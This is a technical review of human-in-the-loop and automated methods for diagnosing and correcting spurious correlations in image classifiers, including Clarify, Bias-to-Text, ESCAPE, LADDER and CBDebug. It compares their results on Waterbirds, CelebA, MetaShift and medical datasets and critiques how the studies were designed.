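Clarify shows the user labelled images held out from training, one class at a time. Images that the classifier got right appear on the left and those it got wrong on the right. In one example, a classifier should tell squares from ovals but has learned to classify by colour. Every image shown is a square, but the squares on the left are blue and those on the right are red. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it" with the word "red".

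The program then needs to find the red squares, which it does with CLIP. CLIP turns an image $I$ and a text $T$ into two lists of numbers, $e_i$ and $e_t$, that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T)=\frac{e_i\cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

If an image's similarity to the phrase exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program treats the image as containing what the phrase describes. It displays the matching and non-matching images side by side, along with an *error score* that measures how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct answers. Suppose 80% of the misclassified squares lie above the threshold and 90% of the correctly classified ones lie below it. The two shares average 0.85, so the error score is $2\times(0.85-0.5)=0.7$. The score is 0 for a phrase unrelated to the mistakes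 and 1 for a phrase that separates them perfectly from the correct answers.

The user can set the threshold after looking at some images or let the program choose the threshold that gives the highest error score. The user can try as many phrases as they like. For each class, the program retrains with the phrase that has the highest error score.

### Retraining on the larger of two losses

The phrase and the threshold come from the held-out images, but the program applies them to the training images as well. It divides the training images of the class into a subset $D_>$ above the threshold and a subset $D_<$ below it. It then retrains the last layer of the network, with all other layers frozen, to minimise

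$$\max\big(\mathcal L(f_\theta,D_>),\ \mathcal L(f_\theta,D_<)\big)$$

where $\mathcal L(f_\theta,D)$ is the average loss of the classifier $f_\theta$ on the subset $D$. A classifier that relies on the background does well on one subset and badly on the other, so it has to find a feature that works on both.

Here is one step with invented numbers. A user has described the errors on waterbirds as "forest", and 5% of the waterbird photographs match that description. The average loss is 1.20 on these and 0.10 on the rest, which corresponds to probabilities of about 30% and 90% for the right class. A small change in the weights would lower the first loss to 1.12 and raise the second to 0.11.

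| | Forest (5%) | No forest (95%) | Average over the class | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 1.20 |
| After the change | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.161 | 1.12 |

Ordinary training would avoid this change because it minimises the average loss, but Clarify makes it because the larger of the two losses falls. If the loss on the forest photographs later drops below the loss on the other subset, training switches to that subset. The program compares the two losses again for each small batch of images. The formula leaves out the landbirds, but training has to include them, since a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would have a low loss on both subsets.

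### Phrases against group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, also minimises the largest loss across groups, but it uses groups that people have labelled, whereas Clarify splits one class according to CLIP's prediction. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes deep feature reweighting (DFR) as retraining only the last layer on held-out images balanced across the groups. The frozen layers may respond to beaks as well as to water. In the balanced images, water no longer helps predict the class, so the retrained last layer should rely on beaks.

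For the user study, Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific, all native speakers of English with some programming experience. After a short tutorial, each participant described the errors on the class with the highest error rate in Waterbirds, and did the same for CelebA. The researchers then retrained a classifier with every phrase. The table compares the results with those of other methods on the same network, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. All the methods train only the last layer.

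| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of 26 participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Clarify, phrase by one of the researchers | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
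| DFR, with group labels | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The average participant's feedback produced better results than training with task labels alone, but worse results than either method that uses group labels, DFR or Group DRO. On Waterbirds the gain over ordinary training was 6.4 points, and Group DRO was still 11.5 points ahead. On CelebA the gain was 52.6 points, but weighting the two classes equally would have provided 34.7 of those points without any feedback. Results varied more between participants on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, than on CelebA, with 3.1. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 12 points, more than with DFR or Group DRO.

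The figures for the participants are also too favourable, because they are based on each person's phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy. Nobody could choose a phrase this way in practice, since computing worst-group accuracy requires the group labels that Clarify is supposed to replace. A user would have to go by the error score, and the phrase with the best error score often isn't the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, nine of the 19 phrases listed as the best by error score are "men" or "males". Only four of the 26 phrases with the highest worst-group accuracy mention men, and others include "smiles", "pink", "buns" and "white backgrounds". Lee and colleagues don't report the average accuracy for the phrases with the best error scores.

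It's hard to see how "smiles" could help a classifier recognise blond men. Minimising the larger of two losses may help with almost any split of the blond class, because it gives more weight to difficult images. The improvement could also be due to chance, since CelebA's smallest test group has very few images and each participant could try several phrases. Retraining with randomly chosen words would show how much the phrase's content matters, but the study doesn't include this control for these two datasets.

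The choice of network and training procedure also has a large effect. Ordinary training reached 63.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but only 7.9% in earlier results they quote for the same network, a far larger difference than the average phrase makes. With a larger version of CLIP, ordinary training reached 79.5%, and a researcher's phrase raised this by only 2.3 points to 81.8%, compared with 88.5% for Group DRO. On CelebA, however, a phrase still raised the larger model's result from 25.7% to 88.8%, slightly above Group DRO.

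Clarify, however, takes much less annotation time, averaging 2.7 minutes per dataset. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. At the MNIST rate of 4.4 minutes per 100 labels, labelling would take about 3.5 hours for Waterbirds and 119 hours for CelebA. Even if people labelled group membership ten times as fast as handwritten digits, CelebA would take almost 12 hours. DFR takes less annotation time than Group DRO when it uses group labels only on held-out images. Lee and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not like for like, because the methods use different kinds of information.

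### Wrong diagnoses and misread phrases

A phrase can fail because the user has misjudged what causes the errors, or because CLIP doesn't match the phrase to the right images. The user can tell which by looking at how the program sorted the images. If the images matched to "red" include many blue squares, CLIP is matching the phrase poorly, and "red square" or "crimson" may work better. If the matched images are all red but the error score is still low, colour doesn't explain the errors, and the user can try another property, such as size or orientation.

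Many of the participants' diagnoses were vague. Some people entered "birds" for Waterbirds and "hair" for CelebA, which fit nearly every image in the class. CLIP still gives each image a different score, so the program can split the images, but the split may depend on how large or clearly visible the bird is. Others entered "not blond" for photographs labelled as blond, which repeats the classifier's mistake without explaining it. Lee and colleagues also found that some participants noticed only very obvious features, such as a large object in the picture.

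The description "darker blonde hair" looks similar to "not blond" but is more useful. Participants noticed that the classifier often failed on dark blond and bleached hair, which the researchers had not known. CelebA's standard group labels record only one confound, gender, so the usual worst-group accuracy can't show whether a correction for dark blond hair worked. Some of these photographs may also be borderline cases with disputable labels.

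Other phrases may be sound diagnoses that CLIP can't easily match to images. One participant wrote that the classifier failed on people whose skin colour is similar to their hair colour. Recognising this means comparing two parts of the same photograph, which a single similarity score may not capture. "Length of leg" has a different problem, because it doesn't specify whether the legs are long or short.

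A negated phrase can still produce the right split even if CLIP's scores for it are reversed, because the retraining formula treats the two subsets alike. CLIP may well respond to the word "water" in "no water", for example, and give high scores to photographs of lakes. Both "water" and "no water" are among the Waterbirds phrases that gave participants their best worst-group accuracy.

Rewording can't help when a fault has no short description or lies outside what CLIP has learned. Lee and colleagues give medical and scientific images as examples. A radiologist might describe a tumour's margin precisely and still get a useless split.

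### Thirty-one error patterns in ImageNet

Researchers already know the confounds in Waterbirds and CelebA. To look for unknown ones, Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They excluded classes that the classifier almost always got right or almost always got wrong. A program then captioned the images in the remaining classes and extracted up to 50 keywords per class. Lee and colleagues examined the 100 classes whose keywords had the highest error scores, with ten suggested keywords displayed for each.

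They found 31 error patterns. The classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but got every sliding door on a car wrong. It also had trouble with terrapins in ponds, partridges in tall grass and weasels in snow. Some of the patterns are kinds of object that the classifier needs to recognise better, such as a "tea cup", rather than misleading backgrounds that it should ignore. Clarify corrects both in the same way, by giving more weight to the subset with the larger loss.

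Retraining with the 31 phrases raised average accuracy on the difficult subsets from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points. The improvement is modest, since the classifier still got more than 70% of the difficult images wrong. But it required only those phrases and no new photographs, whereas group labels would have required annotators to go through the training images of every affected class.

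The starting figure of 21.1% probably exaggerates how badly the classifier does on these subsets in general. The researchers looked for phrases that separated right from wrong answers on the same images they later used to measure accuracy, with only 50 images per class, so some of the patterns could be accidents of the sample. Most seem to be real, because the original classifier also did worse on the difficult subset in 25 of the 31 classes on ImageNet-V2, a second collection of test images.

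### Keywords from captions

If a program can suggest keywords, it may not need a person to write the phrase. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, present a method called Bias-to-Text that works without one. A captioning model describes the misclassified images of a class, and a second program extracts common keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by comparing its average similarity to the misclassified images with its average similarity to the others:

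$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" 2.24, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits both sets equally well. For blond hair, "man" scored 1.06. To correct a classifier, Kim and colleagues selected keywords with scores above 1.0, used CLIP to assign every training image to a group, and then trained with Group DRO on those groups.

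| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO, groups from keywords | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The keywords did as well as the true labels, with differences small enough to be noise. The scores are higher than those of the Clarify participants, but the ordinary training results also differ between the two papers, so the setups probably weren't the same. The method also had some human help. On Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues gave CLIP text of the form "a photo of a bird in the [group]". This wording implies that the groups differ in their surroundings, so someone who didn't know the confound wouldn't know to use it.

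Lee and colleagues compared their own phrases with keywords from Bias-to-Text on the 31 ImageNet classes, retraining in the same way with the highest-scoring keyword for each class. The keywords selected much easier images, on which the classifier was already right 45.2% of the time, and retraining reduced this slightly to 44.3%. For bighorn sheep, the top keyword was "goat", which is close to the class name, while the researchers had written "rocky hillside". For "spotlight", the top keyword was "street lamp", which applied to a single image. The researchers' phrase was never the top keyword and was among the top ten for only five classes.

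This suggests that the content of a phrase matters, since retraining with poor keywords brought no benefit. It is less convincing as a comparison of people and programs, because the researchers had already found a pattern with Clarify in each of the 31 classes and had chosen their phrases to fit these images. Their test also used the top keyword even when its score was low. For "loupe", a small magnifying glass, the top keyword was "black" with a score of 0.01, far below the cut-off that Kim and colleagues used for Waterbirds. Kim and colleagues intend the keywords as suggestions and leave the final decision to a person. The ImageNet study used its own suggested keywords in the same way.

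### How many wrong associations people find

Neither study measures how many of a classifier's faults people overlook. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ESCAPE*, tested this by planting several faults at once. They removed images from a collection of cats and dogs so that grass, people and blue objects such as jeans were associated with dogs, and cages and red or pink objects with cats. They asked 22 students with experience in machine learning or statistics to identify which associations the classifier had learned.

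Half of the participants used ESCAPE, which places similar images near one another on a map and shows which images in any region the classifier got right and wrong. Users can also cut images into pieces and group similar pieces into a concept. ESCAPE represents the concept by the average of the pieces' internal representations, so it doesn't depend on a phrase that CLIP might encode incorrectly. The other half of the participants saw only a table of errors and a list of images with the true class, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence.

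| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simple list |
|---|---|---|
| Cage and cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass and dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person and dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object and cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The ESCAPE users made 22 of the 55 possible discoveries, and the others made eight. A good display therefore helps a lot, but even technically trained people missed more than half of the faults. Almost everyone missed the two colours, which were rarely visible in the test images. Ahn and colleagues put people's precision at 0.75 and their recall at 0.39, so the faults people named were usually real, but they missed most of the faults present. A person using Clarify would probably also find the common faults first, and a phrase describing one fault doesn't correct the others.

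ESCAPE can also remove a concept without retraining on a larger loss. If $v_c$ represents the concept and $v_i$ a training image, the program replaces $v_i$ with

$$v_i-\frac{v_i\cdot v_c}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}\,v_c$$

which deletes the part of the image's representation that points in the direction of the concept. With $v_i=(3,4)$ and $v_c=(1,0)$, for example, the result is $(0,4)$. Removing "grass" from 200 training images raised accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. Removing it from 200 random images instead of those most associated with grass lowered accuracy slightly, to 91.5%. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much the correction helped cats on grass.

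### Language models that write the diagnosis

Keywords are crude descriptions, and a list containing "boat", "ocean" and "lake" still leaves someone to realise that all three indicate water. In LADDER, Ghosh and colleagues give this job to a language model, which reads text about the images and proposes explanations for the errors. This differs from using a language model to judge the concepts in a bottleneck, as in the CBDebug experiments, because LADDER has no list of concepts to start from. For each class, it works as follows:

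1. The program translates the classifier's internal representation of each image into the space that CLIP uses for images and text. It then subtracts the average for the misclassified images from the average for the correctly classified ones.
2. From a collection of captions or medical reports, it retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference. For waterbirds, these include descriptions of gulls on docks and ducks in the ocean.
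3. The language model reads the sentences and proposes features on which the classifier may depend. For each feature, it also writes several sentences describing how the feature might appear in an image.
4. The program uses these sentences to find images that lack the feature. If the error rate on them is at least 10% above that of the whole class, it accepts the feature as a likely cause.
5. It marks each feature as present or absent in a set of held-out images, balances the set and retrains the last layer, as in DFR. Each feature gets its own last layer, and for a new image the program uses the one whose feature matches the image best.

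The fourth step tests the language model's explanation against the classifier's results, much as the error score tests a phrase in Clarify. One test showed that the classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds but only 68.6% of other waterbirds. The usual group labels for land and water don't record this pattern.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on photographs and on three medical datasets. In the medical datasets, the classifiers do worst on patients who have the disease but lack a feature that often accompanies it, such as the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

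| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Chest X-rays | Mammograms, RSNA | Mammograms, VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

LADDER had the highest score on every dataset, although its lead over Group DRO on CelebA was only 0.8 points. It used no group labels, and Ghosh and colleagues put the total cost of the language model at about $28. At the $15 an hour assumed earlier, that would pay for less than two hours of annotation.

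The medical results depend on text and models that specialists had already produced. LADDER used radiology reports and versions of CLIP trained for chest X-rays and mammograms. This addresses ordinary CLIP's weakness on medical images but shifts work to the people who write the reports and train the models. Results on chest X-rays were worse with descriptions written by other models than with real reports. Ghosh and colleagues still expect clinicians to check the proposed causes before anyone retrains the classifier, so clinicians would accept or reject an explanation of the error instead of writing one.

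A language model can also use information that isn't visible in an image. LADDER used the records attached to the mammograms to find that the classifier was 19.5 points more accurate for patients aged 70 or over than for younger ones. Someone comparing the classifier's correct and incorrect answers in Clarify would have had little chance of noticing this.

Clarify, Bias-to-Text and LADDER all need labelled images that a classifier has misclassified. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find and name misleading associations in vision-language models without a specified classification task, for cases where performance has no clear measure. Such a method could be applied to CLIP, whose own biases can distort how the first three systems sort images.

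## Turning rejected concepts into example weights: CBDebug

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) presents CBDebug, which requires less of its user than Clarify, where the user has to work out why a classifier makes mistakes and put the cause into words. CBDebug shows a person the concepts that a bottleneck model already uses, and the person rejects those that shouldn't matter. It then converts the rejections into a weight for every training image and retrains the model on the weighted images.

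### Why deleting a concept is not enough

The obvious way to act on a rejection is to set the concept's weight in the final layer to zero. In an earlier workshop version of the work, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, Enouen and Galhotra gave two conditions under which this fails. If the list of concepts is incomplete, little of use may remain after the deletion. If the concepts are entangled, the remaining ones may still carry information about the deleted one.

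Retraining after the deletion can bring the confound back through a different concept. One bottleneck for Waterbirds relied on "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After deletion and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" was among its five most important concepts for that class. Another bottleneck, trained to tell cats from dogs, replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom" as a sign of a cat. The training images hadn't changed, so concepts associated with indoor scenes were as useful for recognising cats as before.

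The same thing happens with part-prototypes. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one part-prototype from a network and refitted the final layer, the weight of a fairly different one roughly doubled, compensating for the loss. Making the concepts statistically independent doesn't necessarily help either. Sinha and Zhang cite an experiment in which concept scores still leaked information about the task label after the experimenters had explicitly decorrelated the concepts.

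### A network of patches and a list of phrases

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two kinds of model. PIP-Net is a part-prototype network, but it differs from the one that ProtoPDebug corrects. Its part-prototypes don't belong to particular classes, and they compete for each location in the image, so their activations there add up to one. The score of class $c$ is

$$\sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,s_k(x),\qquad w_{c,k}\ge 0$$

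where $s_k(x)$ is the highest activation of part-prototype $k$ anywhere in image $x$. As the weights can't be negative, a part-prototype can count for a class but never against it. With the image network that Enouen and Galhotra used, PIP-Net has 768 part-prototypes, according to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), although only about 100 to 200 of them played a role in these experiments.

The other model is a *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*. It takes the embeddings of a trained network, here CLIP, and scores each image on a list of phrases such as "lake" or "hooked beak". A linear layer then predicts the task label from these scores, and a penalty on its weights leaves only about 10 to 30 phrases in use. Neither model requires concept labels.

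### Weighting images so that the background stops helping

CBDebug first scores every training image on the rejected concepts, using the model's own detectors. If a person has rejected "forest" and "lake", each image gets two scores. CBDebug then finds weights for the images so that these scores no longer predict the task label.

CBDebug computes its weights with a technique that Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019) developed in *Permutation Weighting* to estimate the effects of treatments without a randomised trial. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to older patients. Comparing treated and untreated patients then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. The technique weights the patients so that both groups have the same age distribution, as they would if a coin toss had decided who got the drug. In CBDebug, the scores on the rejected concepts take the place of the treatment, and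 the task label takes the place of age.

To find the weights, the program does the following:

1. It makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the concept scores among the images and leaves the labels where they were. In the copy, the scores and the labels have nothing to do with each other.
2. It trains a classifier to tell whether a pair of scores and label comes from the copy or from the real data.
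3. It gives image $i$, with concept scores $a_i$ and label $y_i$, the weight

$$u_i=\frac{p(\text{shuffled}\mid a_i,y_i)}{p(\text{real}\mid a_i,y_i)}$$

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the real data and much more common in the shuffled copy. If the classifier assigns the image a 0.8 probability of coming from the shuffled copy, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A waterbird on a lake is typical of the real data. If the classifier assigns that image a probability of 0.2, its weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, a sixteenth of the forest image's weight.

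When the two datasets are equally large and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the weight equals

$$\frac{p(a_i)\,p(y_i)}{p(a_i,y_i)}$$

which is how often the combination would occur if scores and labels were independent, divided by how often it does occur. For Waterbirds this can be worked out from the group sizes, on the assumption that the concept scores reveal the background perfectly. The last column of the table gives the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra measured for one participant's rejections.

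| Group | Training images | Expected if independent | Ideal weight | Measured weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The measured weights only partly correct the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Before weighting, 95% of the waterbirds are on water. After weighting, those photographs still make up about 60% of the waterbirds' total weight. A complete correction would reduce this to 26%, the share of water backgrounds in the whole training set. One reason may be that the concept scores identify the background imperfectly.

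Enouen and Galhotra divide the images into five parts and weight each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so no classifier weights images it was trained on. They repeat this for five different shuffles and average the results. The number of parts also affects the weights. The rarest group's average weight was 5.5 with two parts and 8.3 with ten.

Arbour and colleagues also assume that every combination has some chance of occurring. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, there would be no such images to give extra weight to. In the ProtoPDebug experiment, every training photograph of an affected species had a confounding coloured square, so weighting alone could not have corrected that network.

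### Pasting the confound onto other images

Large weights have a drawback even when the rare images exist. If 56 photographs count seven times as much as usual, training can become unstable, and any peculiarity of those photographs counts seven times as much too. The third step therefore changes some of the common images. The program alters image $i$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

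where $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights, and $\gamma$ is 2 in most of the experiments. If the weights run from 0.25 to 4, the program always alters an image with weight 0.25, never alters one with weight 4, and alters one with weight 1 in 64% of cases.

For PIP-Net, CBDebug alters an image by pasting five patches onto it, each from a training image that strongly activates a rejected part-prototype. A duck on a lake may get patches of bamboo while keeping the label "waterbird", which makes bamboo a less reliable sign of a landbird. For the post-hoc model, CBDebug blends the photograph with a synthetic picture of a rejected concept in a three-to-one ratio. It chooses the rejected concept at random, so it can add more water to the duck photograph, which does nothing to break the association between water and waterbirds.

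### Six debugging sessions

Six graduate students in computer science took part in the user study. Each judged both models on two tasks, Waterbirds and a version of *MetaShift* with 2,738 training photographs of cats and dogs, in which the confound is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Participants saw the ten patches that most activated each part-prototype for PIP-Net, and read the list of phrases for the post-hoc model. Each task and model had three trained networks, and two participants judged each network.

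The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Standard deviations are over the three networks for the original models and over the six sessions for the others.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Deletion | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
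| Deletion, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – | – |
| Weights only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug (both) | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

With PIP-Net, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on MetaShift, and average accuracy by 1.4 points on both. On Waterbirds, the weights or the altered images alone did little better than deletion, and only the two together gave a clear gain. On MetaShift, the difference between CBDebug and the weights alone is well within the spread of the results.

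Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but seriously harmed the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the harm comes from the post-hoc model's short concept list, because a model with only 10 to 30 concepts has few others to use. There may also be a simpler cause. If a linear layer loses most of its evidence for "waterbird" and nobody refits the other weights, the totals shift towards "landbird" for every image. That would also explain the very large standard deviations, since the size of the shift depends on which phrases a participant deleted.

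CBDebug's largest gain, from 25.8% to 51.9%, came with the weakest of the original models. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, an ordinary linear layer on CLIP's features, with no bottleneck or feedback, reached 63.4%. CBDebug therefore made up part of a shortfall that the bottleneck itself may have caused. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a similar problem on UrbanCars, another set of images with known confounds. Most methods for removing bias from a classifier on frozen CLIP features left it with lower worst-group accuracy than no correction, which is a further reason to include the plain linear layer in such comparisons.

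The participants also had an easier task than they might have in practice. Their instructions explained confounds with the example of wolves and snow, and told them that the experimenters had added some suspicious phrases to the post-hoc model's list. The list for Waterbirds also included the bird attributes from CUB so that the model would still have concepts after participants deleted the backgrounds, but a real model might not have other concepts to fall back on.

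Reviewing 100 to 200 part-prototypes with ten patches each means looking at 1,000 to 2,000 patches. Group labels would require looking at 4,795 images for Waterbirds and 2,738 for MetaShift, so the reduction in views is modest, although ten similar patches side by side are faster to judge than ten separate photographs. The post-hoc model requires far less work because the participant reads a few dozen phrases at most, regardless of the number of images.

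### Why ProtoPDebug brought no gain

ProtoPDebug, which penalises a network for activating on stored cut-outs of rejected parts, changed neither PIP-Net result, although it had worked on both coloured squares and natural backgrounds in Bontempelli and colleagues' experiments. Enouen and Galhotra's experiment doesn't show why, but the two settings differ in several ways that could explain it.

If a network may no longer respond to a blue square, only the bird in the photograph gives it the same information. In a forest, however, a network that may not respond to bamboo can use trunks, leaves or shade instead. Bontempelli and colleagues met this problem with natural backgrounds and dealt with it by asking for feedback again after each retraining. The participants here gave feedback only once. This also handicapped CBDebug, but its weights apply to whole images, so they can make shade and leaves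 less useful to the network even if the participant rejected only bamboo.

PIP-Net also makes substitution easier. Its activations at each location must add up to one, so a patch of bamboo always activates at least one part-prototype. If three part-prototypes have activations of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for that patch, and a penalty pushes the first down to 0.05, the others must rise to a total of 0.95. In the network for which Bontempelli and colleagues designed the penalty, a patch can be far from every part-prototype and activate none of them. That network also had only two part-prototypes per species, while PIP-Net has hundreds that could replace a penalized one.

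The comparison may also understate what ProtoPDebug can do, because Enouen and Galhotra describe only its penalty for rejected parts, not the reward for approved parts that contributed much of its gain on chest X-rays. Still, Donnelly and colleagues also got disappointing results when they tested ProtoPDebug on networks for birds, cars and dogs. Accuracy fell as they used it to remove up to 100 part-prototypes. They chose these at random, so many were probably useful. But accuracy held up under two other methods that also removed the part-prototypes, so losing useful parts can't explain the whole drop.

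### A language model as the judge

The post-hoc model's concepts are phrases, so a language model can also supply the rejections. Enouen and Galhotra used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. They asked it whether each phrase was a confound, which they defined as something that isn't a physical attribute of the object and may occur with the label only because of a bias in the data. On average, it rejected more phrases than the participants did.

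This made it easy to add two datasets, CelebA and ISIC. ISIC is a collection of skin lesion images with seven confounds, including rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles. Seven confounds make 128 combinations, too many for worst-group accuracy, so the ISIC figures are AUCs in per cent, where random guessing scores 50. The other figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Original model | Deletion | Weights only | CBDebug |
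|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |
| MetaShift | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |
| CelebA | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 51.3 ± 3.9 |
| ISIC (AUC) | 39.3 ± 3.7 | 41.7 ± 16.9 | 52.6 ± 5.2 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

The language model's rejections worked about as well as the participants'. CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift with the language model's rejections, and 51.9% and 89.3% with the participants'. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

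On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The altered images seem to have lowered accuracy here, because the weights alone reached 53.3% on the worst group and 73.9% on average. Lee and colleagues got 65.8% from a different CLIP classifier just by weighting the two classes equally. Some of the 42.6-point gain may therefore reflect how poorly the original model handled the rare class.

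Not all the concepts the model used after CBDebug are sensible. Its main signs of dark hair changed from "male face", "blackness", "box" and "building" to "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". The gender concept, "male face", is gone, as intended, but someone reviewing the new list would want to remove about half of it in another round.

### Methods that need no feedback

Some methods try to counteract confounds without anyone identifying them. They assume that a network learns the confound early and easily, so the images it gets wrong are likely to be those where the confound is misleading. *Just train twice* trains one network for a while, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. *Learning from failure* trains two networks at the same time. It encourages the first to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, and trains the second with more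 weight on images that are hard for the first.

Enouen and Galhotra ran both methods with PIP-Net and compared worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Just train twice | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 |
| Learning from failure | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Enouen and Galhotra conclude that CBDebug can outperform such methods. The evidence is reasonable on Waterbirds, where CBDebug led the better of the two by 4.0 points, but weak on MetaShift, where it led by only 1.3 points. Learning from failure also did better than deletion, ordinary retraining and ProtoPDebug, which all used the participants' feedback, so the feedback helped little unless the program used it well.

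The experimenters chose the two rival methods' settings by average accuracy on held-out images, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels. This restriction is realistic, but rare groups have little effect on average accuracy, so the chosen settings may have been poor. Using group labels on a small held-out set to choose them might have narrowed the gap between these methods and CBDebug.

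### Labels that the model writes itself

CBDebug turns judgements about concepts into example-level supervision. If a participant rejects 20 part-prototypes on Waterbirds, the program computes 20 scores for each of 4,795 images, or 95,900 in total, and combines each image's scores into one weight. These weights serve the same purpose as group labels, but the model generates them. Methods based on CLIP also use a model to generate this supervision. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), a vision-language model infers the background of each image from text descriptions, and training treats the resulting groups as if people had labelled them.

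The labels can be no better than the detectors that produce them. If a part-prototype responds to both bamboo and greenish plumage, rejecting it gives every greenish bird the wrong weight. *Personalized Interpretability* cites a measure of this problem called purity, the share of a part-prototype's patches that show its most common part. PIP-Net's purity is 0.92 with the image network that Enouen and Galhotra used and 0.63 with another common one, so the choice of network could decide whether the method works. They also observed that part-prototypes were less cleanly separated on MetaShift than on Waterbirds. Participants agreed about what to reject 82.4% of the time on MetaShift and 97.9% on Waterbirds, and the gain was smaller on MetaShift.

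A user can split a mixed part-prototype before judging it. In the system presented in *Personalized Interpretability*, the user sorts some of the part-prototype's patches into two piles, such as bamboo and plumage. The program then copies the part-prototype and trains the original on one pile and the copy on the other, with the rest of the network frozen. Sorting takes a few more clicks, but the user could then reject the bamboo and keep the plumage.

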